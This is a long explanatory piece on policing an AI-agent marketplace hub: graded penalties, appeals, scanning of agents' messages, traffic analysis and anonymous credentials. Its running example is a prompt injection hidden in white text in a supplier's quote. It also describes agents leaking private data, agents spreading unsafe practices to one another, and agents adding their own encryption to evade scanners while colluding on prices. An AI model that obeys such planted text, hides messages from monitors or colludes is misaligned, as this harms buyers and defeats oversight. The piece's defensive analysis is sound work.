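Suppose Harlow earns 600 dollars a day, or 25 dollars an hour, and an attacker could steal 1,400 dollars during the hour the hub takes to investigate. A one-hour quarantine is then worthwhile if p is above 25 / 1,425, or about 2%. A week's suspension would cost an honest Harlow 4,200 dollars. If it prevented another 1,400 dollars of theft, p would have to exceed 4,200 / 5,600, or 75%, for the suspension to be worthwhile. Software can therefore impose a short quarantine on weak evidence, but someone should review the case before a long suspension.

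Phronesis proposes graded penalties for EigenFlux. The hub blocks content in prohibited categories before anyone receives it. Repeated or systematic violations lower an agent's reputation, and the hub then matches it less often and shows its offers to fewer agents. Severe or intentional violations can get the agent removed. The hub would try to block Harlow's quote immediately, because content that exploits how agents process instructions belongs to the category with the most direct harm.

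The mildest of these penalties may be the hardest to contest, because a supplier that gets fewer matches may assume business is slow and not realize it has been penalized. Lowering reputations would also require EigenFlux's planned reputation system.

EvoMap's *Reputation System* describes a similar scale on another agent network. A first quarantine adds 5 penalty points, a second within 30 days adds 15, and a third within 90 days adds 30. EvoMap halves some other penalties for newcomers. This helps honest newcomers who make mistakes, but it would also give cheats a reason to start again under a new identity. EvoMap partly offsets this by giving newcomers much less credit for good work.

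### Warnings that reach other hubs

If Harlow's agent belongs to five hubs and one suspends it, it can still operate on the other four. The draft proposal *ERC-8259* includes a shared threat registry on a blockchain, which services could use to distribute warnings in a standard format. An issuer could also revoke Harlow's credential, with the same delays as any revocation. Reid and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to announce that a credential has been cancelled without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it.

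A mistaken warning can spread between hubs as quickly as a correct one. Four hubs might suspend Harlow because of the first hub's warning, and a fifth might then treat their suspensions as independent evidence. To prevent this, each warning should identify the original case and expire unless someone renews it. Hubs that received the warning also need to receive any correction.

### Blocking the operator

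Blocking a single agent achieves little if its operator can start another in a few minutes. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million Moltbook agents to only about 17,000 people. If those people run all the agents, they have an average of 88 each, and a hub that removed one agent per complaint would leave such an operator with 87. Defences against whitewashing therefore attach the record to the operator.

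But blocking the operator can also shut out people who did nothing wrong. Suppose Harlow rents its agent from a software company that runs agents for 300 suppliers under the company's domain. Blocking that domain would also cut off the other 299 suppliers. The hub therefore needs to know both who runs the software and on whose behalf.

The hub should choose what to block based on the cause of the harm. If a thief has Harlow's key, the hub should cancel the key and let Harlow register a new one. If a software update makes the agent misbehave, the hub can block that version. Excluding the whole company makes sense if Harlow planned the attack or keeps ignoring warnings about a fault it could repair.

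### False reports and automated reports

An attacker can also use false reports to get an honest agent blocked. Suppose a competitor runs 200 agents, and each of them accuses Northfield of fraud. If the hub suspends any agent after 50 complaints, it will suspend Northfield within seconds.

Franking stops invented messages, and the hub can require a stamp to show that the reporter had contact with Northfield. The hub can also count the 200 agents as one operator. None of this stops a competitor with several shell companies, or a prompt injection that makes other firms' agents file complaints. The number of reports should therefore affect how soon someone looks at a case, but the evidence should decide the penalty.

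Even honest agents can swamp a hub. If 100,000 agents each receive 40 messages an hour and wrongly report one in a thousand, the hub gets

100,000 × 40 × 0.001 = 4,000 false reports an hour

A reviewer who needs five minutes for each report can handle 12 an hour, so the hub would need 333 reviewers on duty around the clock. Software has to reduce their workload first. It can reject reports with invalid stamps and group those with the same text. One account on Moltbook posted 60 duplicates of its attack, and a reviewer could handle 60 complaints about them as a single case.

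The hub could also charge for reports or fine those who file bad ones. But if every rejected report drew a fine, a small workshop that wasn't sure what it had seen would keep quiet. Agents may already report too little. Reid and colleagues warn that language models give praise too much weight compared with criticism when passing on information about reputations, and want platforms to reward negative reports. It would be fairer to fine only those who fabricate evidence or knowingly make false accusations. The hub can give later reports from careless reporters a lower priority instead.

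### Notice, appeal and repair

In Harlow's case, the hub quarantines the agent, confirms the message and suspends the agent. It should send a notice with the following information:

- the action it took, when it began and when it will end
- the message and the rule that led to it
- whether software or a person decided
- how to appeal, and by when the hub will answer

The notice has to reach a person at Harlow, because an attacker may control the agent or the suspension may stop it from receiving anything.

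Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact triggers of automatic limits on shared resources, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. A hub can still tell Harlow which rule it broke and show it the evidence without revealing the threshold. Protecting the reporter is harder, because the quote may reveal that the factory complained. Harlow might then refuse to sell to the factory, and no formula can prevent that.

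Harlow's staff examine the agent's logs and trace the white line to a manufacturer's online catalogue. An attacker had changed the catalogue, and Harlow's agent had copied the product description into its quotes. The stamp was valid and the accusation of fraud was wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, which labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label as agents pass the text on. With these labels, Harlow could have found the source in minutes.

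Someone who didn't order the suspension should decide the appeal, and a language model shouldn't decide it alone. The reviewer could first let Harlow answer enquiries again, then restore its right to collect deposits once it has installed a filter.

Besides lifting the suspension, the hub has to issue new tokens, correct Harlow's reputation record and withdraw its warnings to other hubs. It should tell buyers who blocked Harlow over the case that its appeal succeeded, but it can't force them to trade with Harlow again. The manufacturer also needs a warning, because its catalogue may still be infecting other suppliers' agents.

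### Recovering money

If the factory's limit had been higher and the 1,900 dollars had gone to the attacker, blocking the agent responsible would not have returned the money. Reid and colleagues recommend several controls that members can agree on before anything goes wrong.

**Clearance periods** delay the final transfer. If the hub held the deposit for 24 hours, the factory's accountant could stop the transfer the next morning. However, an honest supplier would also have to wait a day.

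**Cancellation windows** let a party withdraw from an agreement it has made. Reid and colleagues caution that these work only at human speed. By the time a person cancels, the supplier's agent may have ordered materials from three other companies. Buyers could also abuse the right by ordering from four suppliers and cancelling three. Cancellation windows therefore suit large and unusual commitments better than routine orders.

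**Dispute-resolution clauses** name an arbitrator and define what counts as evidence. Without them, each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and neither has to give way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its agent spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware. During the negotiation, the company realizes it meant 10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong and expects payment, so the company must rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

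The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which has helped businesses settle disputes for a century, wants to make such terms readable for agents. Its Legal Context Protocol (LCP), covered in Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, lets agents find and verify the terms of a deal, each side's consent to them, and the procedure for disputes. Any organisation with a web server can adopt it without a blockchain or an intermediary. Its backers include Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair.

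Before paying a deposit, the factory's agent could use LCP to check which country's law applies and who would hear a complaint. The hub could publish its own membership terms in the same way, so that a suspended supplier could appeal to an outside arbitrator rather than depend on the hub to correct its own mistakes.

The AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, wants dispute resolution "delivered at machine speed". That is realistic when a log records the answer, such as whether a payment arrived before a deadline. It is much less realistic for Harlow's case, where somebody had to find out how a white line got into a catalogue. Biometric Update relays the protocol's launch announcement and gives no figures on disputes the protocol has helped to resolve. LCP also can't help the factory if nobody knows who operates the other agent.

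### Who pays for a wrong block

If Harlow was suspended for three days, it lost about 1,800 dollars in earnings. The factory reported in good faith and shouldn't have to pay. The attacker should, but Harlow will probably never find him.

The hub could pay compensation out of its members' fees. If it wrongly suspended 20 suppliers a month at an average loss of 1,800 dollars each, the total would be 36,000 dollars a month, or 36 cents for each of 100,000 agents. Having to pay would also give the hub a reason to answer appeals quickly, but it could make the hub too reluctant to suspend harmful agents.

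One compromise is to pay nothing for the first few hours, when the hub has to act on incomplete evidence, and a fixed amount for each day after its deadline for answering the appeal. The amount should be somewhat below a typical supplier's daily earnings, because otherwise a supplier with few orders could make money by provoking its own suspension.

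## How much of the agents' messages does the hub have to read?

When the factory reports a message, the hub sees only that message. It could catch more harm by reading other messages too, but agents' messages contain things their operators wouldn't show to strangers. A request for filters may mention the factory's stock levels, the price it paid last year, and a login for booking deliveries at its warehouse.

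Agents also tend to send more than a task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation to the user but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The researchers tested teams of agents on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. Private data that the task didn't need appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs and in the agents' messages to each other in 68.8%.

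The agents belonged to the same team and ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer agents may be more careful with strangers. But instructions in a prompt are a weak safeguard, since El Yagoubi and colleagues note that agents often disregard them when coordinating.

A hub that stores such messages is also an attractive target. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, Moltbook's open database exposed credentials, private messages and almost 35,000 email addresses of agents' owners.

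### Seven options and two test cases

Two cases show what a hub gains by reading more of the agents' messages. The first is Harlow's quote with the hidden instruction in white letters. In the second, the purchasing agent, trying to be helpful, pastes the password for the factory's warehouse system into a message to Eastgate. Nobody has attacked the agent, and Eastgate may not notice the password or may choose not to mention it.

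The table lists the options roughly from the most to the least intrusive.

| Option | What the hub learns | Hidden instruction | Leaked password | Whom members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and store everything | All content | Can block it and find earlier copies | Can block it, but keeps a copy | The hub, its staff and its security |
| Scan everything, keep only alerts | Flagged messages | Can block it if the scanner recognises it | Can block it if the scanner recognises it | The hub to delete the rest |
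| Open 1% of messages at random | The sampled messages | Likely to find it after many copies | Misses it 99% of the time | The hub not to open more |
| Scan at the sender's or receiver's end | Nothing, or alerts | The receiver's scanner can stop it | The sender's scanner can stop it | Whoever writes and updates the scanner |
| Scan in an attested enclave | Alerts | Can block it if the scanner recognises it | Can block it if the scanner recognises it | The chip's manufacturer and the authors of the rules |
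| Read only reported messages | The reported messages | Acts once a receiver notices | Rarely learns of it | Receivers to notice and report |
| Read nothing | No content | Can't detect it | Can't detect it | Each operator's own defences |

### Reading messages at the hub

A hub that stores every message can check old ones against what it learns later. Once it knows about Harlow's white line, it can search last month's messages for the same text and warn everyone who received it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) lists other advantages of scanning on a central server. The server's owner can use large models, keep the detection method secret, and compare messages across many accounts, as spam filters do.

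The drawback is a huge archive. With 100,000 agents that each send 40 messages an hour, the hub would add 96 million messages a day to it, including any that contain the factory's password. Anyone who broke in could search them all.

Automatic scanning reduces the archive if the hub deletes every message that doesn't raise an alarm. The scanner catches the same harms at delivery, but the hub can't look later for an attack that the scanner missed. Members also can't check from outside whether the hub deletes anything.

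Sampling exposes fewer messages to staff, but its value depends on how often the harm repeats. Suppose the hub opens 1% of messages at random and Harlow's agent sends its quote to 300 buyers. The chance that the hub opens at least one copy is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, it would take 100 copies to find the first. The password crosses the hub only once, so the hub has a 1% chance of seeing it. A hub can also open messages when something looks suspicious, such as a supplier suddenly writing to hundreds of strangers. That would help with Harlow but not with the password, which is part of an ordinary conversation.

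A hub that can open any message it picks must be able to decrypt all of them. The hub could instead choose a message at random and ask the receiver to reveal it, using message franking to check that the text is genuine. Receivers would have to keep their messages for a while, and the hub would need a penalty for receivers that refuse.

### Scanning at the sender's or receiver's end

A scanner can instead run on an operator's own computers, where the messages are readable anyway. It checks outgoing messages before encryption, and incoming ones after decryption but before the model reads them. The messages can then stay end-to-end encrypted as they pass through the hub. Gosmar and Dahl point out that a monitor beside a single agent can also remove personal data from what the agent sends. But every agent then needs its own monitor, which may not be worthwhile for very small agents or those that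 send a lot of messages.

The factory has to run the scanner in both test cases, because Harlow won't check his own quotes if he is a fraudster, and Eastgate has no reason to reject a password it receives by mistake. The factory also has an advantage over the hub, because it knows its own passwords and can search its outgoing messages for exact matches.

*SoK*, which surveyed research on moderating encrypted services up to 2022, found that exact matching almost never raises a false alarm, while machine-learning classifiers typically flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless items. But exact matching is the easiest method to evade. For example, a hub searching for a password would miss it if an agent put a space in the middle.

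How much the hub learns depends on where the alerts go. If they go only to the factory, the hub learns nothing new, which *SoK* calls full client privacy. If the scanner also sends flagged messages to the hub, the factory has only partial client privacy, because the hub sees all of those messages, including any flagged by mistake.

A scanner can't read messages if the sender and receiver cooperate to hide them. *SoK* explains that they can agree on a key and add their own layer of encryption inside the official one. This takes people some technical skill, but software agents could do it with a few lines of code. Four suppliers' agents could therefore fix prices together and hide their messages from a scanner, whether it runs at either end, at the hub or in an enclave.

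### Scanning inside an enclave

An enclave lets the hub scan messages on its own servers without its staff seeing them. The process could work like this:

1. The hub publishes the scanner's code and rules, along with their hash.
2. The factory's software asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that the hash matches. It then encrypts its message so that only the enclave can open it.
3. The enclave decrypts the message, scans it and encrypts it again for the receiver.
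4. The enclave tells the hub either "pass" or "alert" and deletes its copy.

The hub can block Harlow's quote or the password before delivery, but it makes errors as often as an ordinary scanner. Harlow can't switch off the enclave, unlike a scanner at Harlow's end.

The protection depends on the hardware. *SoK* warns that many side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use, have extracted encryption keys from enclaves. The survey dates from 2023, so newer chips may resist some of these attacks. Most of the enclave designs it covered mention attestation, but only one let anyone other than the server check it. On a hub, the members must be able to check the attestation because they need protection from the owner.

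Even a single alert can reveal a lot if the hub chooses the rules freely. For example, a rule could raise an alert whenever a quote exceeds $1,024. With 11 such yes-or-no questions, the hub could work out any whole-dollar price from $1 to $2,048. The published hash therefore has to cover the rules as well as the program. But if the rules are public, an attacker can privately test different wordings until one passes.

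A company that blocks its own access to its customers' data also gives up some control over that data. Eigen Labs, which is a different company from EigenFlux's maker, Phronesis, offers a service that runs agents in enclaves. Its *agentkit terms* state that the company can't read or change content inside the enclave, and reserve its right to remove content that is accessible outside.

### Reading only reports, or nothing

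If the hub reads only reported messages, it can act against Harlow once a buyer notices the white line. It probably won't hear about the password leak, because the factory doesn't know about it and Eastgate has little reason to mention it.

A hub that reads no messages can still require agents to ask permission before they contact a stranger. The Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on online platform safety, includes this rule in its proposals. The rule would reduce unwanted messages, but the factory had asked for quotes and would have accepted Harlow's request. With such a hub, the factory's own defences would matter most. Its payment gateway stopped the 1,900-dollar deposit without anyone at the hub reading the quote, and regular password changes would limit how long Eastgate could use the leaked password.

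### EigenFlux's rule for direct messages

Matched agents exchange direct messages through EigenFlux, and Phronesis requires the hub to keep enough visibility into those messages to enforce bans, act on reports and detect patterns.

Besides hiding messages from the hub, end-to-end encryption by *SoK*'s definition lets the receiver detect any alteration and lets both ends confirm each other's identity. Phronesis's rule is partly compatible with this:

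- **Enforcing bans** only requires the hub to know which account is sending, so it can refuse messages from a banned agent without reading them.
- **Acting on reports** is possible with message franking.
- **Detecting patterns** is compatible if the hub looks only at traffic, such as one agent writing to 300 strangers in an hour. The hub can't see that all 300 messages contain the same white line.

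The hub could find identical messages by asking agents to send it a hash of each message. *SoK* rejects this as incompatible with end-to-end encryption, since the hub could guess a message's content and check the guess against the hash. The random number in a franking tag prevents such checks but also stops the hub from using the tags to find duplicates.

EigenFlux could therefore encrypt direct messages end to end if it limited pattern detection to traffic and to messages that members report. But "enough visibility" is flexible enough that an owner could also use it to justify reading everything. Phronesis also wants to clean untrusted content and block prohibited material before delivery. Doing this for direct messages would require reading them at the hub or running scanners in enclaves or at the endpoints.

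EigenFlux's README doesn't list message encryption among its features. According to the README, the public hub runs the published code, so anyone can audit how it processes agents' data. This is useful, but members still have to trust that the servers run that code, unless the hub adds attestation.

### The case for inspection

*Keeping the Hub Honest* argues that a hub's power to route information brings an equal responsibility, because a hub that can route everything can also route harmful information. The practical argument for inspecting messages is that harm can spread before anyone reports it. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven case studies of agents that could use tools and communicate with several parties. The agents' failures included revealing sensitive information and passing unsafe practices on to one another.

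Suppose every agent that reads Harlow's white line copies it into messages to two new agents every ten minutes. The number of affected agents triples each time, so after an hour there are

3⁶ = 729

If the first report arrives then, the hub has 729 agents to deal with. A scanner that stops 80% of the copies would reduce the average number of new victims per agent from 2 to 0.4, and the total after an hour to

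1.4⁶ ≈ 8

This calculation assumes that each copy has an independent chance of being caught. If the text never changes, a single scanner will probably stop every copy or none. The benefit is more reliable if operators use different scanners, because one may catch a wording that another misses. Abelson and colleagues also recommend varying detection algorithms between users where possible, so that a single failure doesn't expose everyone.

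The Integrity Institute goes further and proposes doing without end-to-end encryption, arguing that encryption prevents platforms from offering any protection based on content. This is true of a platform that reads messages only on its own servers. But the argument leaves out scanners at the endpoints, which can protect a user without revealing anything to the platform.

### The case against, and the replies

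Apple announced in August 2021 that users' devices would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud storage. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, 14 security researchers responded to this plan and similar ones. They concluded that no design for scanning on users' devices would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people's privacy and security at undue risk. Apple delayed the launch after other researchers published attacks on its matching method.

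In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) disagree. They found no reason why scanning at the ends couldn't be safe in many situations, though they say it needs more research. Levy worked at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, but the paper isn't official policy.

**Function creep** means that a system built for one purpose gradually takes on others. Abelson and colleagues argue that once a scanner is on every device, only a policy decision keeps it from searching for something else. Their example is Green Dam, a program that China required on new computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. A hub's scanner could start by looking for hidden instructions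 and later collect the prices of the hub's members.

Levy and Robinson propose that child-protection organisations around the world agree on one list of known images. Cryptographic checks would show that scanners use only this list, and auditors could inspect the list in private. This is reasonable for known images, but a hub has no complete list of hidden instructions because attackers can always write new ones. The hub would have to use a trained model, and an auditor would find it much harder to establish everything a model flags than to inspect a list.

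**False alarms** reveal innocent messages if alerts go to the hub. At the rates in *SoK*, a classifier that checks 4 million messages an hour would wrongly flag 40,000 to 400,000 of them. Levy and Robinson reply that a case goes through several independent checks before it reaches the police. Such checks could protect Harlow from a wrongful suspension, but each person who checks a flagged quote also sees its prices.

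Scanners can also create **security holes**. A scanner on a user's device gives attackers a copy to study, and its update system gives them a way to reach every device at once. Green Dam had a bug that let any website take control of a user's computer. On a hub, a break-in at the company that updates the scanner could expose thousands of operators, including those that encrypt all their messages. An operator can reduce this risk by running the scanner in a closed environment where it sees only the message it is checking and can't reach files or the internet.

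**Tampering** matters because a criminal can disable a scanner on his own device. Levy and Robinson concede this problem when two offenders exchange images, but argue that a child contacted by an offender is unlikely to disable a scanner that protects her. The same reasoning applies to the two test cases, since the factory wants to find both the white line and its own password. It doesn't apply to suppliers that collude to fix prices.

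Abelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between antivirus software, which protects the user, and the scanners they oppose, which work against the user. A scanner that the factory chooses and controls is closer to antivirus software. Levy and Robinson describe a similar design, in which a language model on the user's device looks for signs of grooming, warns the potential victim and encourages her to report the conversation. The platform sees the conversation only if she reports it. Under this design, the factory's scanner would hold Harlow's quote back from the purchasing agent and offer to send it to the hub.

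This is the best of the replies, but it doesn't settle the argument. Abelson and colleagues say that their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies, and *SoK* warns that a small change to the code would be enough to send local alerts to the service. A large company can choose its own scanner and review each update, but a two-person workshop will probably install whatever the hub provides, so it still faces the risk of function creep.

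### Limiting what messages can contain

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that passively reading agents' messages cannot, in general, certify that they leak nothing private. It also shows that a hub or operator can limit leaks by restricting what agents can send.

If a message can take only K different forms, it can carry at most

log₂ K bits

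of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In the test by Pandey and colleagues, a small language model read incident records and sent each incident to one of 16 destinations. A trusted converter replaced the model's free text with a fixed code for the destination, or with "reject" if the text was unusable. This left 17 possible messages, so each could carry at most about 4.1 bits.

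The actual limit on private information is much lower, because the task determines which code is correct. An agent that always sends the correct code has no choice left with which to reveal anything else, so it can leak only through wrong codes. For a private yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false at every destination, Pandey and colleagues prove that

leaked information ≤ 2 × error rate

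The model chose the wrong destination or produced unusable text in 1.4% of cases, so a message could reveal at most 0.028 bits about the fact. Someone guessing the fact from the code would be right at most 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. The converter preserved the receiver's decision in all 57,344 comparisons.

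The test used synthetic records and only one model, but the limit comes from a proof. The limit requires a converter that the agent can't bypass. It applies only to a single message, so small leaks about the same secret could add up over many messages.

For the filter purchase, the hub could define a form with fields for the product number, quantity, price and delivery date. Harlow's white line and the factory's password would have no field to go in. The hub wouldn't have to read the completed forms, because the factory's software could enforce the format before encrypting its own messages and after decrypting Harlow's, as long as the agent can't bypass that software.

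A price is harder to restrict than a destination because it has no single correct value. If the purchasing agent can make counter-offers to the cent, the cents in each offer have 100 possible values and can carry up to 6.6 bits. Ten counter-offers could therefore carry a random ten-character password drawn from 64 characters, which contains 60 bits. Requiring whole-dollar prices would prevent the agent from using the cents this way, at almost no cost to the factory. The agent could still encode information in the dollar amounts, but doing so would also change the deal.

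The main drawback is inflexibility. The factory couldn't ask whether a filter fits an old duct with a bent frame, and Northfield couldn't explain why a delivery is late, unless somebody had added a field for it. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover receivers that need free text. A hub could still require forms for quotes, orders and payments, and let agents use free text for questions that don't fit. Operators would then need scanners only for the free text, and could keep the agent that writes it away from passwords and customer records.

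## Can a hub police a network without learning who talks to whom?

End-to-end encryption hides what the purchasing agent writes, but whoever delivers a message still has to know where to take it. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, describes what remains visible of each message as

(source, destination, time, length, direction)

Direction shows whether a message is going out or coming back, which is useful to an observer even if the agents hide their names. The descriptors of all messages together form the communication graph, a map of the contacts between agents.

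Suppose the purchasing agent encrypts everything, and the hub's log for one morning shows this:

| Time | The purchasing agent writes to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Northfield, Eastgate, Harlow and a fourth supplier | 2 KB each |
| 9:04 to 9:31 | Northfield, eleven times | 1 to 3 KB each |
| 9:33 | An agent that checks companies' credit | 1 KB |
| 9:36 | An agent that reviews contracts | 240 KB |

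The hub's owner can tell, without reading any of the messages, that the factory has asked for four quotes, negotiated with Northfield and is probably about to sign a contract. If Eastgate could buy this information at 9:37, it might still have time to make a lower offer.

Hosting providers could also watch who talks to whom. Dangol looked up who hosts the 1,424 remote endpoints in the public registry of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. Cloudflare fronts 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together front 75%. Each provider sees only the traffic to the servers it fronts, which could be a large part of the graph but not all of it.

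### How well an observer can read the pattern

Dangol tested how much the descriptors reveal by connecting official A2A sample agents, which ran on OpenAI and Gemini models, into 270 workflows. These covered nine classes, each with three variants. Given only the descriptors, a classifier identified the right class 67% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. It reached this accuracy from the first 40% of a workflow.

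An observer who wants to profit has to choose which workflows to act on. Dangol measures this with the capture ratio:

capture ratio = (informed hits − blind hits) / (perfect hits − blind hits)

Suppose 30 of the 270 workflows are large purchases, and a rival can interfere with 30 workflows. The rival would hit 3.3 large purchases on average if it chose at random, and all 30 if it had perfect knowledge. Dangol's observer had a capture ratio of 0.63, which corresponds to about 20 hits. When it had to choose after the first fifth of each workflow, the ratio was 0.41, or about 14 hits.

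In a closed test, Dangol also let an observer race a victim's agent for scarce slots. The observer won essentially every valuable round, whereas guessing would have won 17% to 50% of them, depending on the scenario. When the victim's agent padded its opening messages to a uniform size, the observer did hardly better than guessing.

The same method classified agent traffic less accurately (66%) than traffic between the internal programs of a large cloud service (92%), so agent traffic isn't unusually easy to read. Dangol argues that the danger lies in who can watch and how quickly they can act on what they learn. Agents of different companies communicate across networks that neither company controls. The classifier's accuracy fell to 18% on variants of patterns it hadn't seen before, so the factory's weekly filter order is more exposed than a one-off purchase. The study is a preprint by a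 single researcher and tested workflows made by combining sample agents, so the percentages may differ for real businesses.

Agents can disguise their traffic, but this takes much more bandwidth. In a live test with six classes, where guessing gives 17% accuracy, Dangol gave agents fresh identifiers and had them send uniform blocks of data at regular intervals. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99% to 32% but took about five times the bandwidth. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing took constant dummy traffic and 16 times the bandwidth. Disguising traffic also helps little if only some operators do it. In a simulation where half of the agents providing services used fresh identifiers and uniform blocks, the observer still identified 91% of workflows.

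### Why policing needs linked records

Fresh identifiers protect the factory because nobody can tell that two messages come from the same agent. But a hub's trust mechanisms depend on recognising an agent when it returns. If Northfield's agent used a new name for each of its 40 messages an hour, the hub would record 40 agents that each wrote once, with no baseline to compare them with. Northfield's 18 good and 2 bad reports would be spread across 20 names. Harlow's agent could return under a new name seconds after a suspension.

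Several cryptographic methods let a hub learn some things about an agent but not others. Which jobs the hub can still do depends on the method.

| Method | Rate limits | Behaviour baselines | Reputation | Blocking one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym for each context | Within the context | Within the context | Within the context | Within the context |
| Anonymous proof of an attribute | No | No | Only what the agent chooses to show | No |
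| Single-use tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Credential with a hidden balance | Yes | No | A rough score that the hub can't see | If the hub notices the abuse at once |
| Nymble | Within one short period | No | No | For the rest of the day |
| BLAC | No | No | No | Yes |

### A separate pseudonym for each context

The factory can use one name for buying filters and another for buying copper, so that nobody can combine the two records. To stop it from creating fifty names for filters, the hub can have the agent's software compute the name:

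pseudonym = H(secret, context)

Here H is a hash function, the secret belongs to a credential that each operator can get only once, and the context is a label such as "filters". An operator always gets the same pseudonym within a given context. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed the pseudonym correctly, without revealing the secret.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) uses a similar value for automated web clients. The value depends on the website's domain and the current time period, and the site uses it to refuse a second credential to the same client in that period. A hub that used such a value as a pseudonym could choose the length of the period. A one-month period would give Northfield time to build a record, but the record would start over the next month.

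Within a context, the hub keeps its usual tools and has access to the whole graph. It can't carry a warning from one context to another, so a supplier it bans for selling fake filters could keep selling copper. The separation fails if the factory gives the same delivery address under both names.

### Proving an attribute without giving a name

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed the first fully anonymous credential scheme in 2001, according to *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025). On a hub, it could work like this:

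1. An issuer checks the factory's company papers and signs a credential that lists its attributes, such as "registered company".
2. The purchasing agent asks a supplier for its trade prices.
3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it holds a credential with a valid signature and the required attribute. It shows neither the credential nor the signature.
4. The next time, the agent creates a new proof that nobody can link to the earlier one.

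Huang and colleagues include such proofs in their identity framework for agents. The hub can still enforce rules about which kinds of agents may take which actions, but it can't count an agent's requests or tell whether a thousand agents are sharing one credential.

Some kinds of reputation are also compatible with unlinkability, which conflicts only with systems that track everybody's dealings. Two agents that trade repeatedly can keep their own records of each other. Dangol suggests that an agent could prove that a verifier has confirmed a certain number of completed tasks at a certain quality, without revealing its customers. However, an agent that chooses which of the verifier's statements to show will leave out the bad ones, so the verifier would have to include failures in the total. It would also have to date each statement so that the agent can't keep showing old ones.

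Detailed attributes also make an agent easier to identify. If only three buyers on the hub make ventilation equipment and have a budget above 50,000 dollars, a sender that proves both facts must be one of those three.

### Single-use tokens

Privacy Pass is a protocol for limiting how often somebody uses a service without tracking them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how an AI platform could use it to limit each user's agents, for example to 100 requests an hour. The tokens rely on blind signatures, like the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers of Friedman and Resnick:

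1. The agent picks a long random number and sends it in disguise.
2. The platform confirms that the user has tokens left this hour, and an issuer signs the disguised number.
3. The agent removes the disguise and spends the token by showing the number and the signature. The website, or here the hub, checks the signature and refuses any number that it has seen before.

A toy example with RSA, a common signature method, shows why the disguise works. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power.

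- The agent picks 5 as its token and 2 as its disguise. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
- The issuer signs 7 and returns 7⁷, which leaves 28.
- The agent divides by 2 and gets 14.
- The hub checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the hub sees 5 and 14. A different disguise would have turned some other token into 7, so the issuer and the hub can't match their records even if they cooperate. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

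Privacy Pass is widely used. According to Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), Apple uses it for Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute, Google uses it in Chrome for hiding users' network addresses, and Kagi uses it for private searches. But Mozilla attributes this success partly to the small number of parties involved, which agreed in advance whose tokens to accept. A hub with thousands of operators and many issuers would be harder to organise.

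The tokens can enforce rate limits but do little else. Nobody can cancel a token after the issuer has signed it. If the hub detects an attack by an agent, it can refuse that request, but the agent can use its remaining 99 tokens for further attacks. The issuer also can't tell which user to deny new tokens.

### A balance that the hub can't see

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), which Cloudflare has tested in a small MCP demonstration, give the hub more control. The agent carries a credential with a hidden balance, for example 100 credits.

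1. The agent proves that its balance is high enough, and reveals a one-time serial number so that it can't use the same credential twice.
2. The hub sets a price for the request, perhaps 1 credit for an ordinary message and 30 for a suspicious one.
3. The hub returns a new credential with the balance reduced by that amount. It sees neither the balance nor the new serial number.
4. If the hub is confident that the request is an attack, it returns nothing and the agent has no credential left.

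The balance works as a simple reputation score that the agent carries. In Cloudflare's measurements, each use took about two milliseconds of computing time on each side. But the agent has to wait for the new credential before sending its next message, so asking four suppliers for quotes at once would require four credentials.

A bigger problem is that the hub has to impose any penalty when it handles the request. Harlow's quote looks normal when it arrives, so Harlow's agent receives its new credential. If the factory reports the white line an hour later, the hub can't tell which of the credentials now in use is Harlow's.

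### Blocking an agent without identifying it

Nymble and BLAC, two academic systems from 2007, can block an anonymous user even when the complaint comes late. They were designed for websites such as Wikipedia, which want to stop vandals who hide behind anonymity networks.

**Nymble** divides the knowledge between two managers. On a hub, it would work as follows:

1. The first manager checks something scarce, such as a company registration, and gives the agent a pseudonym. This manager doesn't learn which hub the agent wants to use.
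2. The second manager sees only the pseudonym and the name of the hub. It issues a ticket for each short period of the day, for example one every five minutes.
3. The agent shows the hub its ticket for the current period. The hub can't link tickets from different periods.
4. When a complaint comes in, the hub sends the ticket in question to the second manager, which returns a secret value called a seed.
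5. The hub uses the seed to compute that agent's remaining tickets for the day and refuses them.

The manager derives each period's seed from the one before with a one-way function:

seed₂ = f(seed₁), seed₃ = f(seed₂), and so on

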